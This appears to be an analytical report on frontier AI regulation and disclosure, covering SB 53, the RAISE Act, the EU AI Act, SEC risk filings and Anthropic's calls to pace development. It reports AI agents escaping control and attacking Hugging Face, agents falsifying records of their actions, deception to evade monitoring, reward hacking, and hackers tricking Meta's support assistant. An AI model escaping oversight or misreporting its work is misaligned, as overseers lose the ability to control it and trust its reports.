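California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict successor, SB 53, a year later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first law of its kind in the United States. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

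These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

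SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

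The law doesn't define how much risk is too much. Each developer sets its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. But publishing the framework lets outsiders check whether the company keeps its promises. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

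Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This rule could apply to exaggeration as well as concealment, and it protects a developer whose honest and reasonable warning turns out to be a false alarm.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be fined. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law is probably a stronger deterrent.

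### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

Developers have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
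- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

OpenAI's agents injured nobody, and no one has suggested that they did $1 billion of damage. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considered this a mistake. One could argue that the fourth category applied, since METR found that some agents had falsified records of their actions, but a company deciding whether to report itself would have had several ways to argue that it didn't.

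This is a serious flaw in a law meant to give early warning. An escape that hurts nobody is the best kind to learn from, and a regulator told only about deaths and billion-dollar losses will find out too late. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The complaint alleges that, during the state's investigation, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. In September, OpenAI had voluntarily published six reports of concerning behaviour.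 The two figures may count different things, but the difference suggests that a public body with legal powers can obtain information that voluntary disclosure doesn't provide. Those powers still have limits, since the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

### Protection for employees

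SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and tell the person who made the report every month what they are doing about it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

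However, the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work is protected only by California's general law for people who report lawbreaking, and much dangerous conduct is legal. To be protected, the employee must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person inside the company. Reports to journalists and independent evaluators aren't covered, so the law would have given little help to a researcher whose employer objected to a conversation with METR.

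### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The final version brought the law closer to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) copies most of California's definitions almost word for word, including the four kinds of critical safety incident. New York's law would therefore probably not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face either. For the same reason, how California applies its definitions matters elsewhere, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out.

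New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it happened. The state is also creating an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large developers will fund the office. It can write further reporting rules, so it could close the gap without new legislation. But according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protection that earlier drafts included. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

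The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include grave harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, so developers have to report far smaller accidents than in California.

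A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on its risks. They have two to fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on its type, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They need to publish summaries of their framework and model reports only where this would help to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office may receive a great deal of information that the public does not see.

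| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
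| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Mainly for staff who handle serious risks | None in the act | EU whistleblower directive |

For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum European fine would be €300 million. The EU directive also protects some people who go public after the authorities fail to act, which is close to what the signatories of the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter wanted.

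Some duties have not yet begun. California's first public summary of the incidents developers have reported, with the companies' names removed, is due in January 2027. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, until December 2027 or later.

### Two kinds of materiality

Publicly traded American companies must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. This standard is called financial materiality. The SEC has declined to write special rules for AI and relies on this general test.

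Under the alternative, impact materiality, companies should also disclose risks to the people their activities affect, even if those risks will never cost the company anything. The EU's sustainability reporting rules combine the two as "double materiality", but none of their ten topics deals specifically with AI.

Defenders of financial materiality argue that a company that hurts people eventually pays for it through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, so investors will want to know about serious harms. If they are right, a separate duty to disclose public harms adds little.

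### Matching AI incidents to company filings

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested this argument using 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. A human coder checked samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages and largely agreed with the larger model.

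Most of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. The researchers could use 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed an annual report beforehand and another regular report afterwards. For each one, they checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk, and whether it disclosed it in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching worked. In one, a graduate student asked Google's chatbot Gemini for help with an assignment about ageing, and it told the student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors in January 2024 that its AI work might create risks "related to harmful content", and it repeated the warning in its next annual report, so the researchers classed the incident as covered. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent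 Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. The researchers classed this incident as missed because Alphabet had not mentioned this type of risk in either report.

| Outcome | Type of risk disclosed before? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
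| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

The word "covered" is generous, because a reader couldn't have guessed from Alphabet's sentence that Gemini might tell a student to die. "Missed" can also mislead, because it means only that no filing named the type of risk. The study didn't examine what each company knew, and a company may lawfully leave out a risk too small to matter to investors.

Disclosure rates varied widely by type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures, such as false answers, security flaws and car crashes. They did so for 2% of harms to society (4 of 169 incidents), a category that covers disinformation and surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power. The rate for discrimination and privacy violations was in between, at less than half.

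Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to differences in who can make the company pay. People can complain or sue when a company violates their privacy, but they usually can't when their news gets worse. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what each incident cost them. It also doesn't explain why Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72, even where the AI had injured workers or failed customers. In 2018 an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and injured several workers, and the company mentioned no such risk in its filings before or afterwards. Perhaps no single accident is material for companies of that size.

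### How firm is the gap?

The researchers tested in several ways whether the gap between system failures and harms to society was real. Companies that list many risks will match some incidents by luck, so the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. The real figures were 62% and 1%. Chance might therefore explain most of the advance disclosures about system failures, but not why companies so rarely disclosed the relevant risk before harms to society.

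The gap also remained within companies. Among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds, it was 52 percentage points, compared with 61 points overall. Dating every incident by when a database recorded it, instead of when the harm began, made little difference, as did adding the companies that had supplied an AI model for someone else's product.

The gap depends most on how finely one divides the risks. With 7 broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of harms to society that companies missed fell from 98% to 58%, while the figure for system failures stayed at 33%. The researchers defend the finer division because the broad one would count a warning about inaccurate chatbots as a warning about damage to the whole information system. This is reasonable, but the finding that companies missed more harms to society than system failures is firmer than the 2% figure.

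They also checked whether the disclosed passages described the harm. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, two AI models each judged that the passages did so for 89. One of the models had done the original coding, so the check was not fully independent. That model also classified 43 of the 89 matches as only general descriptions.

The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most for frontier AI, because they did not file with the SEC during the period. Yet the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

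### What large companies say outside their SEC filings

SEC filings are written for investors, so companies might discuss harms to society elsewhere. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents, including annual reports and AI policies, for the same 24 types of risk. Their sample was the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 of the next 900.

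Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). Among the top 100, discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, at 41%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 35%. None of the 100 mentioned the concentration of power or a race between developers at the expense of safety. Experts in the researchers' earlier Delphi survey had ranked both among the most severe risks.

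Across all the risks, the researchers found no relationship between how severe a risk was and how often companies acknowledged it. The correlation was −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. Companies also did not acknowledge a risk more often when the experts held them more responsible for it. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 mentioned discrimination but only 2 mentioned misalignment.

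A company may manage a risk well without publishing anything about it, so these figures don't measure safety. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the incidents of that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic are again absent because they were not publicly listed. Still, companies were free to discuss any harm in these documents, so the results make it harder to blame the SEC's rules alone for their silence about harms to society.

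Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a finding that listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8%, relative to European peers, after the government required them to disclose those emissions in their annual reports. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a similar study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. Both rules required companies to report measurements of their own performance, which most warnings about AI don't include.

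### How compulsory warnings lose information

In 2011 the SEC issued guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks. Allmendinger and colleagues recount that, before then, companies that warned investors about these risks were more likely to suffer a breach later. After the guidance, companies began to include warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the warnings became less predictive of later breaches.

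Suppose, for example, that 20 out of 100 companies will suffer a serious breach. Of those 20, 15 warn investors, and so do 20 of the other 80. A company that warns then has a 43% chance of a breach (15 out of 35), and one that stays silent has an 8% chance (5 out of 65). If all 100 companies warn investors, a company that warns has a 20% chance of a breach, the same as the overall rate. The additional warnings therefore leave investors less able to tell which companies are at higher risk.

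A lawyer has good reason to add the warning anyway. If a false alarm does the company no harm, the threshold C/(B + C) falls to zero, and any conceivable danger is worth listing. The burden falls on readers, who have to find the important risks among the trivial ones.

AI warnings may be following the same pattern. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The share of incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classed as missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But of the 972 times a company in the study started to disclose a new type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the 972 came soon after the release of ChatGPT, when many other companies were also adding warnings about AI.

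Companies also told investors little after incidents, and may have learned little from them. After 746 of the 845 covered incidents, they left the warning unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that type of risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of all 1,901 incidents. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. Meta's next quarterly report, filed 13 days after the attacks began, added wording about AI agents but did not mention the attacks.

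Courts and regulators can, to some extent, discourage companies from describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors in this way about the misuse of user data. But under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can't sue over a pure omission, so a company may find it safer to leave an accident out than to describe it misleadingly.

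Voluntary documentation has the same weakness. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that people publish with their models on Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the writer had left the template blank. Individuals wrote many of the cards, so the result is weak evidence about large companies, but it does show that providing a heading marked "risks" does little to make people describe them.

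Saeri and colleagues propose that every large company report on a short common list of AI risks, with additions for its industry and its role in AI. This would make companies easier to compare, but a fixed list could easily produce another set of identical paragraphs. Their other proposal, that companies say which precaution deals with which risk, is more promising because a specific claim is harder to copy from a competitor and someone can check it. Few of the 71 large companies that reported any precautions had done this.

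### Anthropic's risk report and its prospectus

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of its safeguards and the dangers of its models. Anthropic published one in August 2026. METR reviewed it and concluded in November that Anthropic had understated how much its research was accelerating.

METR, which had seen internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Faster progress means that disclosed assessments go out of date sooner. If progress has doubled in speed, a three-month-old assessment is about as out of date as a six-month-old one used to be. California normally asks for summaries every three months.

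Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could accelerate other developers. The worry is plausible, since rivals would want to copy a method of speeding up research, and faster rivals could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. They also can't judge for themselves how far the August report fell short.

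*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) discusses the custom of delaying publication of software flaws. That custom would work less well here, because no later fix makes it harmless to publish a good research method. Delay could still help, because the details will matter less once competitors have found them independently. In the meantime, Anthropic could show the full evidence to a government office able to judge it. California's rules on redaction are a reasonable model for the public version. When developers redact a document that the law makes them publish, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

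On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the document a company must give the SEC before first selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

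This is far more informative than most of the warnings that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, because it states a threshold and the grounds for the decision. It is still hard to reconcile with METR's account, in which AI had already caused most of a large speed-up. Both could be right if the policy's threshold requires more than METR measured, since METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks. Investors could not resolve the discrepancy from the public evidence because Anthropic had redacted the most useful part.

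The acceleration of Anthropic's research was also easy to classify as financially material, because it affects the company's revenue and legal risks. Investors would want to know about it even if they didn't care about public safety. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company must now update its risk factors regularly. Researchers will be able to compare those warnings with the company's later incidents, as they did for Alphabet.

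## Anthropic's calls to slow down and the charge of self-interest

In October 2025 a co-founder of Anthropic urged the public to demand more information from AI companies. By the end of November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking governments to limit how fast AI improves and had delayed work on Anthropic's next model. Between those dates, the company prepared and completed the largest initial public offering on record.

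David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it frightens governments into making rules that will protect it from competitors. The charge is weak against the disclosure laws that Anthropic backed in 2025 but stronger against the slowdown proposed in 2026, which would suit a company already in the lead. Outsiders can still check several of Anthropic's warnings without knowing why it gave them.

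### Jack Clark's essay and David Sacks's accusation

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it on 13 October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. But he argued that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

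Clark had some evidence for his fear. Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes acted as though it knew what it was. In 2016 he and Amodei had written about a program trained to play a boat-racing game. It drove its boat in circles, hitting the same targets and setting the boat on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Clark thought that language models trained on imperfect measures of helpfulness had the same problem. AI systems were also writing parts of the software that developers use to build later systems. He said that these systems did not yet think about how they would like their successors to turn out, but he could not rule out that they would in the future.

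This is a good reason to worry about how well developers control their models, but it doesn't support Clark's remark that he was "sure it is coming to life". He said in a preface that his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, so the creature is an odd image to choose.

His request was much milder. He wanted AI companies to spend less time explaining their fears and more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and others. "Force us to share economic data", he told people worried about jobs, and he made similar suggestions about mental health, children's safety and misaligned systems. Anthropic already publishes some of this information and could publish the rest voluntarily. The argument for forcing it to publish is that its competitors would have to do the same.

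Sacks replied on X almost at once. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted him saying the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

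One passage in the speech gives Sacks some support. Clark said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which someone looking for a strategy could read as one. In context, he was predicting a crisis and wanted disclosure rules in place before it happened. He did not name a bill or propose a licence.

The underlying dispute was over state laws. Earlier in 2025 Congress had considered a ten-year ban on them, which Anthropic called "too blunt". After the ban failed, the company endorsed California's SB 53. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described both sides as open to a charge of hypocrisy, because Sacks and other White House advisers came from wealthy technology interests, while Anthropic expressed "appropriate fear" and raised billions to advance the technology it feared. Anthropic's usual answer, which Lawfare quotes, is that it has made "a calculated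 bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, it would rather have developers who care about safety at the frontier than leave it to others.

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.

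That is a good answer to the complaint about startups, although slightly overstated, since SB 53 spares smaller developers only its heaviest duties.

### Amodei's rules for discussing risk

In the January 2026 essay that repeated his forecast about jobs, Amodei set out three rules for talking about the dangers of AI: avoid "doomerism", acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene "as surgically as possible".

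He used "doomerism" to mean the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Acknowledging uncertainty meant admitting that AI might progress more slowly than he expected, or that the dangers might never appear. On intervention, he thought voluntary precautions by companies were easy to justify, but that laws can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the danger, and "there is some chance they are right". He therefore wanted limited rules for now, and much stronger ones only with better evidence of an imminent and concrete danger. This follows the general principle that the threshold for acting on an uncertain risk rises with the harm a false alarm would do.

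Amodei also explained why politicians had lost interest in AI risk. He wrote that when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people attracted the most attention, often through sensational social media accounts. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which he thought made a backlash inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, even though he judged the world "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

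This may be right, but Amodei gave no evidence that alarming language caused the change. Donald Trump won the 2024 election, investors put enormous sums into AI, and American officials grew more anxious about competition from China. Any of these could have turned politicians towards AI's opportunities even if nobody had posted anything sensational. Amodei also had a stake in this account. He had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Clark's description of AI as a creature in the dark, published only three months earlier, was closer to science fiction than to the sober tone Amodei recommended.

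The rule against doomerism can also do harm if people apply it loosely. Someone may conclude after careful analysis that a catastrophe is likely, and the label makes it easy to dismiss that person along with the zealots.

### From disclosure to a slower pace

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training on its own if safety required it. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Firstpost reported.

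Anthropic became more alarmed in June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes a report that the company published on the 4th, *When AI Builds Itself*. The report warned that within two years AI systems might design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Fudan read the report as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. According to The Executive Brief, Anthropic insisted that it was asking competitors to prepare systems that would make a pause possible, not calling for one.

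The same month, Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and that disclosure laws like those he had supported in California, New York and Illinois were no longer enough. He wanted mandatory technical testing of frontier models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. In January he had said that stronger rules should wait for stronger evidence, so the change was consistent with his principle, although he was also the one judging whether the evidence was strong enough.

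In mid-September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

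Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, this warning gives a date range, about March to September 2027, but neither gives a probability. Amodei was describing what a swarm could do, so its failure to do so in that period would not prove him wrong. Evaluators could test the claim more directly by running agents in a sealed simulation of the internet with realistic defences and counting the machines they captured.

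His plan had three parts:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
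- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

Amodei also explained that he had opposed a pause in 2023 because it was unclear how anyone would use the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, are a "gold mine" for research on what goes wrong, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but less convincing for laws and institutions, which take years to build and which governments could have started on in 2023.

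He added that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A competitor might point out that it would also tend to keep the companies in their current order, with Anthropic in front.

### Agreement, refusal and a "hoax"

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. Altman's agreement was partly expected, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already endorsed an open letter from AI company staff about the pace of frontier AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies did so within hours of the letter's publication.

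Sacks answered that both companies were free to slow down but should not expect concessions for doing so. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to replacing product liability with an approval process. He argued that lawsuits and market pressure already discipline AI companies.

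Part of this argument is hard to answer, because a company that thinks it is moving too fast can slow down without anyone's permission. But one company's restraint does little about a danger that its rivals are also creating, and antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less. Sacks was inviting the laboratories to make an agreement while refusing them legal protection for it. A narrow antitrust exemption for published safety limits, overseen by a regulator, would be much less like a cartel than a private understanding about release dates. Liability alone is not enough either, since a catastrophe could cost more than any company has.

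President Trump rejected the warnings altogether. AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) quotes his 14 September post saying that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX". A second version of the story, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026), says he was pushing back against Amodei, Altman and Musk and considered himself a sufficient guardrail.

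Trump's tone changed within weeks, and he accepted that AI had risks to manage, though he did not accept Amodei's remedy. On 4 October he announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

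Other critics objected that the call to slow down came from Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. His objection would remain even if Amodei were completely sincere, because being sincere doesn't give anyone the right to decide for everyone else.

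Some people thought the warning too weak. A few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company was gambling with people's lives. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Amodei's strategy of a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that by racing towards superintelligence Anthropic induces others to race too, which is a bad bargain if the standard it sets is "still woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the case for being first.

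### The training delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

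Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic would use the delay, of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Faisal (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the delay if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January.

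Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Two weeks is enough time to run many tests, though perhaps not to understand a surprising result.

The delay is modest. It doesn't affect any model Anthropic already sells, and large projects often start late for ordinary reasons. In June the investor Jen Zhu Scott suggested that Anthropic was interested in a pause because it was "running out of compute and energy", The Executive Brief reported. If computing power was also short in November, the company may have given up little by waiting. The embedded evaluators could settle this by confirming whether the computers and data were ready.

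### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

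They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns a score, which can make it far better at them without improving its predictions of text. A company close to the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable, while relying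 more on the method that taught Clark's boat to drive in circles.

Kaplan's objections are strong, but each company has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, because a limit binds the company that scores best on the chosen measure. Publishing the figures was useful because outsiders can now work out which company a given limit would restrict first.

### What each motive would predict

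Companies that ask to be regulated tend to arouse suspicion. Vice President JD Vance said AI companies are "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe how a law can draw support both from people who believe in it and from people who profit from it. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023. He described worried campaigners as the Baptists and company heads who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. The comparison fits Anthropic less well because the company could easily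 be both. It may believe its warnings and still prefer the remedy that helps it most.

A simpler suspicion, which critics also raised about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos, is that fear works as advertising. The three explanations predict different behaviour.

| | Fear as marketing | Regulatory capture | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Dramatic talk, little effort on binding rules | Rules that cost smaller rivals more, and that override stricter ones | Rules that bind the company itself, with room for stricter ones |
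| Costs accepted | Cheap and well publicised | Mostly costs that rivals would share | Some large costs borne alone |
| Timing | Warnings bunched before a sale of shares | Warnings timed to help favoured bills | Warnings that follow new evidence |
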